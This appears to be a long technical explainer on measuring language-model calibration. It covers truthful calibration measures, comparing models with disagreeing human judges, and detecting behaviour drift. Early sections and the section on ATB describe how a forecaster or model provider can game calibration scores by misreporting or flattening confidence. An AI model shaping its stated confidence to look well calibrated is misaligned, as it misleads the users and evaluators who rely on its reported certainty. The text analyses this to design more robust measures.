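A forecaster has more ways to manipulate its calibration score if it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, describe a sequence that repeats three events: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and an event that always happens. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%.

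Over 100 repetitions, the number of heads will typically differ from 50 by about four. The honest forecaster's 50% forecasts then differ from the observed frequency by about 4 percentage points, and its ECE over all 300 forecasts is about 0.013.

A strategic forecaster can get a calibration error of exactly 0. It also says 50% for the toss. If the coin lands heads, it says 50% for the event that it knows won't happen and 100% for the one that it knows will. If the coin lands tails, it says 0% for the event that it knows won't happen and 50% for the one that it knows will. Each repetition now contains two forecasts of 50%, and exactly one of those events occurs, while the remaining forecast is certain and correct. The forecaster gets this result by throwing away information, and its Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

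Haghtalab and colleagues call this difference in penalties a truthfulness gap. They add up errors over the sequence instead of averaging them, and on that scale the honest forecaster's penalty grows with the square root of the number of forecasts while the strategic forecaster's stays at 0. Apart from proper scoring rules, every existing measure they examined had a gap that grew with the length of the sequence. The gap can also arise when no outcome is known in advance. For any series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, they prove that a strategic forecaster can have a much lower smooth calibration error than an honest one.

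A provider that publishes a monthly calibration figure can adjust later confidence ratings to offset earlier errors. If answers marked 90% have been right only 85% of the time by the 25th, the provider can raise that rate towards 90% by marking some near-certain answers as 90%. This isn't possible for a model answering a fixed set of questions with no feedback, because it has no record of which earlier answers were right.

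### Truthfulness, completeness and soundness

A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value, whatever those probabilities are. In sequential forecasting, the true probability is the chance of the next outcome given everything that has happened so far.

A proper scoring rule meets the same condition for a single forecast, and averaging it over many forecasts preserves the property. The average Brier score is therefore truthful, but a measure of calibration also has to be complete and sound. It is complete if the error of a calibrated forecaster goes to zero as the sample grows, and sound if the error of a miscalibrated one does not. The constant 74% forecaster is calibrated, but its Brier score approaches 0.1924 as the sample grows, so the Brier score is not complete and does not measure calibration. Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve.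 Haghtalab and colleagues point out that a measure that is always 0 is truthful.

These requirements seem to conflict. Hartline and colleagues imagine outcomes that alternate between 0 and 1. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated, and so is a forecast that gets every outcome right. A forecast halfway between them alternates between 25% and 75%. It is closer to the truth than the constant forecast, so its Brier score is better (0.0625 against 0.25). But its 25% events never happen and its 75% events always do, so its ECE is 0.25, while the constant forecast's is 0. A calibration measure therefore has to get worse on the way from the constant forecast to the perfect one, while a proper score has to get better.

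### A truthful measure for right-or-wrong outcomes

Hartline and colleagues resolve the conflict by assuming that outcomes are independent and that the forecaster makes all its reports before learning any outcome. Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), splits the answers into two bins at a cut-off. In each bin, the evaluator adds up confidence minus outcome, squares the sum and divides by the square of the total number of answers. The evaluator then adds the two results and averages that total over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 to get ATB.

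For the original invented model, a cut-off between 60% and 90% separates the two groups and gives 0.06² + 0.02² = 0.0040. Any other cut-off puts all the answers in one bin and gives 0.04² = 0.0016. Cut-offs that separate the groups make up 30% of the range, so ATB is 0.3 × 0.0040 + 0.7 × 0.0016 = 0.0023.

The measure is truthful because the variances of independent outcomes add up. If the reports are the true probabilities *p*, the sum in each bin is zero on average, and its expected square is the total of p(1 − p) over the answers in that bin. Adding the bins together gives the same total however the answers are divided. False reports can change the bins, but they can't reduce this noise, and they may add bias:

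expected error = squared bias + Σ p(1 − p) ÷ T²

Here *T* is the number of answers. The usual squared version of ECE also divides each bin's squared sum by the bin's size. With that division, 15 bins have about 15 times the expected noise of one bin, so a forecaster scores better by merging them. Giving every bin the same number of answers also solves the problem, because the division then affects all bins equally.

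Hartline and colleagues also prove that the smallest miscalibration ATB can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the best rate any measure can achieve.

The independence assumption can fail. For example, if ten questions concern the same document, one misreading can make all ten answers wrong. ATB is also harder to interpret than ECE. An ATB of 0.0023 is not an average gap in percentage points, and the expected ATB of a calibrated model depends on the size of the test.

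ATB also gives little protection against the constant forecaster. Suppose two answers have a 25% and a 75% chance of being right. Under ECE, the honest forecaster has an expected score of 0.375, which is worse than the 0.1875 expected for one who says 50% for both. Under ATB they tie, with an expected score of 0.09375 each. The honest forecaster does have the better expected score when the evaluator draws the questions at random, because the expected ATB of a calibrated forecaster is then its expected Brier score divided by the number of answers. With 1,000 answers, the expected ATB is 0.0001870 for the model that states 80% and 65%, and 0.0001924 for the one that always states 74%. But the constant model's ATB has a standard deviation of about 0.00027 from one test to another, fifty times the difference between the models, so one test of this size can't show which is more informative.

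A miscalibrated model can still improve its score on a truthful measure by flattening its confidence. Stating 78% confidence for every answer lowers the original model's ATB from 0.0023 to 0.0016. Truthfulness guarantees only that no false report has a lower expected error than the true probabilities.

### Questions with several possible answers

Lu and colleagues extend the approach to questions with several options. They compare the probabilities for all the options with what happened, square the total discrepancy in each bin and add up the bins. They can also do this for one option at a time and average the results. The bins may depend on the reports but not on the outcomes, and the outcomes must again be independent. The guarantee doesn't cover the binning method of Roelofs and colleagues, because that method sets the number of bins based on accuracy.

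Evaluators of language models usually score only the confidence in the chosen answer, which creates another loophole because the model also chooses the answer. In an example adapted from Lu and colleagues, each question has ten options, and the true probabilities are 50% for A, 40% for B and 10% for C. A model that reports these probabilities picks A at 50% confidence. Whether it is right is then as unpredictable as possible, and its expected squared error over *n* questions is 0.25 ÷ *n*. Another model gives all ten options 10%, and its tie-breaking rule selects C. It is right 10% of the time, as its confidence implies, and its expected squared error is only 0.09 ÷ *n*, so it appears better calibrated despite being much less accurate.

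The correction adds the share of wrong answers, divided by *n*. The expected error becomes 0.75 ÷ *n* for the honest model and 0.99 ÷ *n* for the other. In general, a model now minimizes its expected error by picking the most likely answer and stating its true probability. The added term is never more than 1 ÷ *n*, so it is negligible in large samples. In smaller samples, the corrected error measures accuracy as well as calibration.

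Lu and colleagues tested these measures on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. For one small architecture, they made 40 training runs, saved many versions of the model along the way and recalibrated each version by temperature scaling. They ranked the versions by calibration error and by classification error, then compared the two rankings. For ordinary ECE, the rank correlation was 0.97 with 2,000 bins, about 0 with 20 and −0.28 with five. More accurate versions could therefore appear better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. For the truthful measure that takes one category at a time, the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.99. For the corrected confidence measure, it fell from almost 1 with 2,000 bins to 0.27 with five, but never turned negative.

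This stability is useful, but it is odd to want a calibration measure to match classification error closely. The match arises because, for a calibrated classifier, the expected value of the category-by-category measure is proportional to the classifier's Brier score. Once temperature scaling has removed most of the miscalibration, the remaining differences mostly reflect how good the predictions are.

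The ranking guarantees also assume that the models are already close to calibrated. Lu and colleagues warn that this may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. That warning applies to the aligned models with an ECE above 0.26 in *The Alignment Paradox*, and the experiments on photographs don't show how the measures would rank them.

### Nearly truthful measures for forecasts in sequence

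Haghtalab and colleagues propose a measure to deal with forecasters who learn outcomes as they go. A fair coin toss decides whether each forecast is included, and the measure is the smooth calibration error of the included forecasts, averaged over all possible tosses. A forecaster can't reliably cancel an earlier error because either the error or its correction may be left out.

In the sequence of coin tosses and certain events, this removes the whole advantage of misreporting. For the honest forecaster, each repetition leaves an error of +½ with probability 1/4, −½ with probability 1/4 and zero otherwise. The strategic forecaster makes two errors that would cancel, but each counts only half the time, so their sum has the same distribution and the expected penalties are identical. Misreporting can still help in other sequences, but the honest forecaster's penalty is never more than a fixed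 multiple of the lowest achievable one.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no sequential measure can be exactly truthful, complete and sound at once. Suppose a measure ignores the order of the forecasts, and a forecaster gives the probability of heads for ten fair coin tosses, then forecasts ten events that are certain to happen. All the tosses land tails with probability 1 in 1,024. An honest forecaster then has ten forecasts of 50% for events that never happened, followed by ten correct forecasts of 100%. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% instead has twenty forecasts of 50%, and exactly half of the events have happened. In long enough sequences, a complete and sound measure must give the second record a lower error. A forecaster who is honest except after this rare run of tails therefore has a lower expected error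 than one who is always honest. The full proof also covers measures that depend on order.

The advantage in this proof shrinks exponentially with the length of the sequence, so a measure could still be very nearly truthful. Gokul and colleagues build one from an existing calibration measure. They subtract an allowance for sampling error, set any negative result to zero, and then add the average squared error with a small weight. The ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable expected error then approaches 1 as the sequence grows. The method requires a uniform bound on how far sampling error can push the original measure above the allowance, which they prove for smooth calibration error and several other measures.

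The main drawback is the allowance, which in one version equals the number of forecasts to the power −1/4. With a million forecasts, the allowance is about 0.03, and the factor exceeds 1 by less than a millionth. With a thousand forecasts, the allowance is about 0.18, which would hide all of the miscalibration in the original invented model. Only the small squared-error term would remain, so the construction suits very long records better than ordinary benchmarks.

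### Is a proper score enough?

An evaluator could avoid these problems by reporting the Brier score or another proper score. It is truthful, and it ranks the model that states 80% and 65% above the one that always states 74%. For calibrated forecasters, ATB contains the same information on a scale that shrinks as the sample grows. A proper score is safer when a company will use the result to choose which model to buy, or when a developer will use it as a training reward, because flattening true probabilities can't improve it in expectation. The reward still has to account for the model being able to choose its answers, as RLCR does by also rewarding correctness.

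A proper score combines calibration with discrimination and task difficulty. A model that claims 100% confidence on easy questions and gets 90% right has a Brier score of 0.10. A calibrated model that is right 74% of the time on harder questions, and always states 74%, scores 0.1924. The overconfident model has the better score because lower is better, but a user who trusts its stated confidence will never check its answers, one in ten of which will be wrong.

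Anyone who uses a fixed cut-off, like the insurer's 95%, therefore needs a separate calibration number. Developers can also use it to judge whether rescaling the confidence could improve a poor Brier score. It should be reported with a measure of discrimination such as AUROC, so that a constant forecaster isn't mistaken for an informative one.

Calibration should also be reported separately because a change in the mix of questions can alter accuracy and the Brier score without affecting calibration. Suppose the model that correctly states 80% and 65% confidence starts getting harder questions, so that only 400 in every 1,000 answers belong to the 80% group. Its accuracy falls from 74% to 71%, and its Brier score worsens from 0.187 to about 0.20. Its ECE is still 0, so the insurer can keep the same confidence cut-off, although it will have to send more answers to the clerk.

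## Comparing a model with people who disagree

The measures described so far need an answer key or a substitute for one, such as a majority vote. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that measuring calibration against a majority vote penalises a model for accurately representing people's disagreement.

Their argument starts from the requirement that a model should count as perfectly calibrated if its probabilities for an item equal the shares of people who choose each answer. Such a model's top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree, so its ECE is above zero. The model could reach zero only by giving 100% confidence on every item, which would misrepresent how people judge the items.

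Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of 4,645 short language puzzles with 100 human judgements each. In most of them, people read a sentence and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. On the SNLI part of the dataset, a hypothetical model whose probabilities matched the human vote shares had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, had an ECE of 0.14 and so appeared better calibrated, although it picked the majority answer only 74% of the time. ChaosNLI's builders chose items on which earlier judges had disagreed, so the effect would be smaller on ordinary material.

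The argument's weak point is the requirement. If a model is meant to predict the majority's choice, and it correctly estimates that 60% of all people would call a comment toxic, it should be certain that the majority will choose "toxic". A confidence of 60% is then underconfident, as ECE implies. But in practice, majorities come from small panels. With the same 60/40 split, a majority of five randomly chosen judges will choose "toxic" 68% of the time, and a majority of 100 will do so about 97% of the time. The calibrated confidence would then depend on the number of judges, even though the comment and the population are the same.

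### Three measures of calibration to people

Baan and colleagues instead compare the model's probabilities with the human label distribution on each item, which needs no bins. Their first measure compares entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely:

entropy H = −Σ p ln p
entropy calibration error = H(model) − H(people)

A negative value means the model is more certain than people are. Pavlovic subtracts in the other order, which reverses the sign. To summarise a dataset, evaluators average the absolute errors.

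The ranking calibration score is the share of items on which the model puts all the options in the same order as people do:

ranking score = items with the same order ÷ all items

The strictest measure, the distribution calibration error, is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

distribution calibration error = ½ Σ |p − q|

Here p is the share of people who choose an option, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum covers all the options.

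### What each divergence penalises

Total variation is one of several common divergences. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has a direction, so it has two versions:

KL(people‖model) = Σ p ln(p ÷ q)
KL(model‖people) = Σ q ln(q ÷ p)

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, M, and averages the results:

JS = ½ KL(people‖M) + ½ KL(model‖M)

In an invented example, people split 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 between answers A, B and C, while the model gives those answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The total variation distance is ½ × (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.05) = 0.40, so 40% of the people would have to change their answers to match the model.

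KL from people to model is −0.294 + 0.832 + 0.069, or about 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Nearly all of the positive part comes from answer B, which 40% of people chose but which had a probability of only 5% under the model. KL from model to people is 0.529 − 0.104 − 0.035, or about 0.39 nats, and the only positive term comes from A, which is more probable under the model than among people. The midpoint of the two distributions is 0.7, 0.225 and 0.075, which gives a JS divergence of ½ × (0.091 + 0.131), or about 0.11 nats.

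The table compares this model with two others on the same item. All three have the same total variation.

| Model's probabilities for A, B, C | Total variation | KL, people to model | KL, model to people | JS | Entropy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.111 | −0.55 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.39 | 0.112 | −0.62 |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.146 | 0 |

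KL from people to model heavily penalises giving little probability to an answer that people choose, and it is infinite for the second model, which gives C no probability. KL from model to people penalises putting probability on answers that few people choose, and it is infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer nobody chose. JS is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats). Total variation weights misplaced probability equally across all answers.

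The third model assigns the people's percentages to the wrong answers, so its entropy error is zero. The ranking score would detect that mistake, but it ignores the size of the probabilities. A model that gave 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 would get a perfect ranking score. The first model gives B and C the same probability, and Baan and colleagues don't specify how to score ties.

Papers also report different measures under similar names. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) uses the square root of JS divergence, known as the Jensen-Shannon distance. The first model has a JS divergence of 0.11, which is a distance of 0.33.

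### Temperature scaling fitted to human votes

Evaluators usually use majority labels to choose the temperature for temperature scaling. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured how well the scaled probabilities match the full distribution of human labels. It did this on two parts of ChaosNLI and on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, labelled by an average of about 51 people each.

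Dogah tested three sizes of image classifier on the photographs and three sizes of language model on each part of ChaosNLI, running each of the nine configurations three times. For each configuration, Dogah fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to the human votes on half the test items, then scored both on the other half. The score, a version of the Brier score, is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. On the invented item, the first model would score 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.05² = 0.285.

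Fitting to the votes gave a better score in all nine configurations. The table shows by how much.

| Test items | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| ChaosNLI, SNLI part | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI, MNLI part | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.074 |

The temperature fitted to votes was also always higher than the one fitted to majority labels, by a factor of about 1.3 for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 for language, so fitting to majority labels smoothed the models' predictions too little. Isotonic regression produced the same kind of gap in all nine configurations.

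The type of label probably doesn't explain all of the language gap. Measured against majority labels on the MNLI items, the temperature fitted to majority labels left an ECE of 0.149 to 0.241, while the one fitted to votes left 0.041 to 0.054. If the type of label were the only difference, the first temperature should have done better. Dogah seems to have fitted it to easier items than the contested ones in ChaosNLI. The two temperatures also minimised different scores, the logarithmic score for majority labels and the Brier score for votes.

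Dogah suggests that the gap grows with model size, but the evidence is thin. For photographs, the gap grew by about 0.001. On the SNLI items, the larger language models were also less accurate (53% for the largest against 75% for the smallest), so the effects of size and accuracy can't be separated. The trend reversed on the MNLI items, but Dogah treats that result as inconclusive because all three models were right only 50% to 53% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The largest language model had 340 million parameters, so the study can't show how current assistants behave.

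Baan and colleagues also found that temperature scaling improved ECE much more than it improved the match with human judgements. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but average total variation fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. It left fewer very bad matches but also fewer near-perfect ones, because a single temperature softens every prediction, including those for examples on which people agree.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a closer match to the distribution of human answers either. In *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2024) studied questions about images, each answered by ten people, and weighted the answers by how sure people said they were. Their newer model had an accuracy of 0.84 and their older one 0.67, but their total variation distances from the human distribution were almost the same, at 0.436 and 0.448. Temperature scaling aimed at accuracy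 moved the newer model further from the human distribution.

### How well aligned models reproduce the spread of opinion

Training on human preferences can turn a modest majority into near-certainty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the result for a choice between two answers. If a share p of people prefer an answer, the best policy under standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is

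probability of the answer ∝ (original model's probability) × p^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. If the original model is indifferent and people split 60/40, the trained model gives the majority answer 0.6¹⁰ ÷ (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰), or about 98%.

The same pattern appears when models have to choose an action. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 language models with people on situational judgement tests, which describe a situation and ask what to do. Where people split about evenly, the gap between the human and model distributions was close to its maximum of 50 for many models, which means each of those models almost always chose the same action. For most models, the gap shrank as human agreement rose.

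Combining different models recovers some of the spread, but not much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to label 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI. Each model gave one label per item, and the researchers treated the 32 labels as a distribution. They then worked out how many randomly chosen people would come equally close to the 100 human votes. The expected squared error for *m* people is

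(average of 1 − Σp²) ÷ m

On the MNLI items, one person's label has an expected error of about 0.454 and the panel's error was 0.197, so the panel was equivalent to 2.3 people (0.454 ÷ 0.197). On the other two parts, it was equivalent to 3.8 and 3.4 people. A similar panel judging the toxicity of online comments was equivalent to 1.5 people.

The models tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps little. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the three parts of ChaosNLI. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones could bring the panel closer to the human votes and make its majority vote more accurate. But the researchers chose and tested those panels on the same items. Their method also records only one answer from each model, so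 it treats a model that gave two answers probabilities of 51% and 49% the same as one that was certain.

A model whose own answers vary too little can still overestimate how much other people's answers vary. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) gave eight models a demographic profile and had them divide 1,000 imaginary respondents among the answers to a survey question. They compared the results with 15 rounds of a large US opinion panel. The simulated groups' answers were more spread out than those of the real groups, with entropy about 0.2 nats too high.

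The models were also poor at combining characteristics. Among real respondents, the views of a group such as Black Republicans were close to what the separate effects of race and party would predict. But in 75% to 82% of cases, a model's error for a combined group resembled its error for one of the characteristics more than the sum of its errors for both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell in the same range, though the researchers tested them on only two of the survey rounds. Comparing a model's answers only with those of the overall population would not reveal this failure.

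Reasoning before answering can make a model better or worse at representing disagreement between people, depending on how developers trained it. In 60 experimental set-ups across three tasks, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that reasoning trained with right-or-wrong rewards made models worse at this, while simple step-by-step reasoning helped models trained on human feedback.

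Training on the actual distributions of people's answers can help a model match them. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) fitted a correction on two datasets and tested it on a third. The opinion alignment score rose from 73.1 to 84.6 for Llama-3-70B and from 74.0 to 81.8 for Llama-3.1-70B.

### Few judges make a model look worse

Even a model that knows a population's exact split on an item will differ from a handful of votes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give an approximation for the total variation such a perfect model would score against *n* judges:

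expected total variation ≈ ½ × √(2 ÷ (πn)) × Σ √(p(1 − p))

Here π is the usual constant. A model that matches the invented 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 split exactly still scores about 0.24 with five judges, 0.16 with ten, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. Testing more items doesn't remove this noise floor, because total variation is never negative, so the errors can't cancel.

Ignoring the noise floor can produce false findings. At first, Rennard and Xypolopoulos's models seemed worst at simulating people with unusual combinations of characteristics, such as Republican atheists. Those groups also had the fewest real respondents. The pattern disappeared once the researchers allowed for sampling noise.

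Subtracting the noise floor from the measured total variation is one remedy, but it overcorrects when the model is far from the human distribution, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge. The first model in the table has a true total variation of 0.40 and would score about 0.44 on average with five judges. Subtracting the floor of 0.24 leaves 0.20, half the true value.

An evaluator can correct squared distance for sampling noise, and the correction is exact on average. Sampling n judges adds (1 − Σp²) ÷ n to the expected squared distance, whatever the model predicts. With five judges, the first model's expected squared distance rises from 0.285 to 0.401. An evaluator can estimate this excess from the observed vote shares as (1 − Σ(vote share)²) ÷ (n − 1) and subtract it. The excess cancels when two models are compared on the same votes, so noisy votes did not create the gaps that Dogah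 found.

KL from people to model has a similar property. On the invented item, using five judges adds about 0.23 nats to every model's expected score, and using 100 adds about 0.01. KL from model to people is infinite whenever an option gets no votes and the model assigns it some probability. With five judges, at least one option on the invented item gets no votes about two-thirds of the time. Adding a small fraction of a vote to every option keeps the score finite, but the size of that fraction can determine the result.

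The choice of divergence also affects whether a model scores best by reporting the population's true shares. Baan and colleagues call their distribution calibration error a proper scoring rule, which holds if the evaluator knows those shares exactly but can fail when the evaluator has only a few votes. If the true shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and each item has one judge, a model that reports them has an expected total variation of 0.58, while a model that puts all its probability on the most common answer gets a better score of 0.50. Squared distance and KL divergence from people to model favour the true shares with any number of judges.

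When the population's shares are unknown, evaluators can estimate the noise by splitting the judges into two random halves and comparing them. The difference between the halves is about twice the floor for the full group, because each half has fewer judges and both halves are noisy. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the differences between halves in real survey groups were within 2% of their formula's prediction.

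The number of judges needed depends on the purpose. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models on varying numbers of votes per item. With three judges, the models made 81% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, and with ten they made 91%. Learning which items are more contested required more judges, with 20 giving 89% of the possible improvement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) similarly found little benefit beyond 20 judges when estimating how polarised people are. These results concern training and polarisation, though, and 20 judges still leave a floor of about 0.11 on the invented item.

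When the correction is uncertain, reporting a range is safer than reporting a single figure. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the best score any classifier could reach given how much people disagree, and finds that this ceiling depends considerably on the estimator. It only claims that a classifier reaches a given share of the ceiling if that holds under the least favourable estimate.

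### When a model should match people

A low divergence is desirable only if the model ought to reproduce the human label distribution. Plank lists several legitimate sources of variation, including ambiguous items, uncertain judges and questions with more than one correct answer. Researchers can't tell these apart from one another or from mistakes using vote shares alone. A 50/50 split could mean that everyone is unsure or that two groups are certain of opposite answers. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that when votes come from several subgroups, the combined distribution may describe none of them.

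The way evaluators ask a question can also distort the distribution of answers. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* compared judgements of the same objects with and without a suggested label. People who saw a suggestion tended to confirm it, which made them look more certain than they were. A statistical correction removed up to about half of this bias.

An ambiguous example from ChaosNLI offers a fairly strong case for matching the spread of people's answers. Given "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", 35 people said the statement "The woman is sewing" was definitely correct, 34 said it was definitely incorrect, and 31 chose neither. The most popular answer won by one vote, so treating it as the truth makes little sense. A model that gives each answer a probability of about a third correctly predicts that readers will interpret the statement differently, and a writing assistant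 could use this to suggest clearer wording. But weaving isn't sewing, so some of the 35 may have confused the two crafts, and a model that matches the votes would reproduce that confusion.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree on moral questions. Suppose 60% of people say it is wrong to lie to a dying relative to spare her distress, and 40% say it isn't. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes the pluralist view that people's values differ and that alignment should explicitly account for this. A 60/40 split is the right target for a model that stands in for survey respondents, but a poor one for a model that gives advice. An adviser could match the split by telling six people in ten that the lie is wrong and the other four that it isn't, even if their circumstances were identical. It would do better to explain both views and the reasons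 for them, but a test that forces a choice between "wrong" and "not wrong" can't reward that.

Matching human answers also makes the moral target depend on whom the evaluator surveys. If most people in a country approve of treating a minority unjustly, a model that matches them will usually approve too. Someone who thinks moral questions have right answers would count some of the variation in people's answers as error, while someone who doesn't may see nothing to correct. Measuring divergence can't settle that dispute, so evaluators have to choose and defend a target before they measure how far the model is from it.

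Matching people is the wrong goal when most of them get a medical fact wrong. In the pharmacy example, eight customers in ten approved of the wrong advice about nosebleeds. A model that gives the wrong answer 80% of the time has a total variation of zero from the customers' votes, while one that gives the correct answer 95% of the time has a total variation of 0.75 and looks badly misaligned. The pharmacy should score the advice against medical evidence and use the votes to measure how common the misconception is.

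Replacing customers with experts would help in this case, but experts disagree too, as the physicians who graded medical answers did. The choice of judges can also change which answer is preferred without changing how the models rank overall. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that expert and crowd majorities preferred opposite answers in about one comparison in eleven, yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order. With only six models, the matching rankings are weak evidence that the choice of judges is harmless, and they don't help a user who receives one of the disputed answers.

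The pharmacy could avoid choosing one target by asking the model for both the probability that its advice is correct and the share of customers who would agree with it. A good model might output 95% and 20%. The pharmacy can check the first figure against an answer key using the ordinary calibration measures, and the second against customers' votes using squared distance or KL from people to model.

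## Detecting change in a model's behaviour

Drift is the difference between two measurements of the same thing:

drift = measure now − measure at the baseline

The measure could be accuracy, the refusal rate, ECE or anything else an evaluator can compute twice. If the insurer's assistant fails 10% of a set of test questions in January and 13% in June, its failure rate has drifted by 3 percentage points. This difference shows a change in the model only if everything else stays the same, including the questions, the settings and the marking standard, since a stricter reviewer in June would raise the failure rate even if the assistant hadn't changed.

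### Where change comes from

A provider can replace a model without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall cite DeepSeek, which has offered several successive versions under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. A provider can also keep the model but change other parts of the system, such as the hidden instructions, the safety filter or the rules that decide which model handles a request. Some customers fix the random seed, which reduces variation in the answers from one version but doesn't stop the provider from replacing that version.

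Fine-tuning is easier to study because whoever fine-tunes a model knows when it changed and can test the old and new versions side by side.

Settings can also change a model's behaviour, including how people access it. Kirgis and colleagues held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some through OpenAI's chat website and some through the programming interface that researchers normally use. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the programming interface. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. An evaluator who used one access method for the baseline and the other for the follow-up would mistake this difference for drift.

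Behaviour can also change within one long conversation, where the baseline is the model's behaviour in the early turns. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* describes dialogues in which every step looks correct but the conversation gradually moves away from what the user wanted. Tests for such effects need a control. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) filled an agent's context with repeated copies of one bureaucratic passage and found that its responses to different test questions became more alike, which looked like a loss of character over time. The effect disappeared with varied text, even at 150,000 tokens, so the repetition had caused it, not the length. Tanner tested only one agent.

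### Drift in answers and drift in calibration

A model's answers can change while its calibration stays the same, and vice versa. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions in January. It gives 90% confidence to 600 answers, of which 540 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 400, of which 240 are right. Its accuracy is 78% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

In June, it might give exactly the same answers but state 99% and 80% confidence. Its answers haven't drifted, but its ECE has risen to 0.134. Alternatively, it might correct 90 of its old mistakes and make 90 new ones, in a way that leaves each group's accuracy unchanged. At least 18% of its answers have changed, but its accuracy and ECE are the same as before. (All these figures are invented.)

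Calibration drift is harder to detect because it depends on accuracy within each confidence level, where there are fewer answers. If only 100 answers from each version have 90% confidence, chance alone can produce a gap of 8 percentage points between the versions' accuracy at that level.

The sample size also has to stay the same, because small samples inflate ECE. For the earlier forecaster who reports true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, cutting a monthly test from 1,000 answers to 200 would raise the expected ECE from about 0.028 to 0.062.

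### Telling change from chance

Two runs of an unchanged model rarely give identical results. If each run has *n* independent answers and the failure rate is *p*, 95% of the differences between runs will fall within about

±1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 900 answers per version and a failure rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two versions' failure rates is 2.8 percentage points, so a smaller gap is within ordinary sampling error.

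A test of this size still won't reliably detect a real change of 2.8 points, because sampling error will push the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. Kaplan therefore reports the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. With 900 answers per version, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the minimum detectable drift is about 4 points. Detecting a change in rare behaviour requires far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

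Asking both versions the same questions usually makes a change easier to detect. Suppose the old version fails 90 of 900 questions and the new one fails 108, and they share 80 of those failures. If the evaluator treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, the increase of 2 percentage points has a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.9 and could be due to chance. A paired comparison takes into account that the versions had different outcomes on only 38 questions, 28 of which only the new version failed. The interval narrows to between 0.7 and 3.3, which excludes zero. Pairing helps less when a model's answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next, because the two versions then share fewer failures.

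Paraphrases have the opposite effect. If the 900 answers come from 150 questions, each asked in six ways, a model that misunderstands a question may fail all six versions. With a correlation of *r* between answers to the same question, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (6 − 1) × r

A correlation of 0.4 triples the variance, so the 900 answers carry as much information as 300 independent ones, and the threshold rises from 2.8 to 4.8 points. Kaplan found increases of up to that size. To account for the correlation, Kaplan computes intervals by repeatedly resampling questions with all their paraphrases.

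A null test checks how much a result varies when the model hasn't changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the versions. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%, so most of the 27% was real change.

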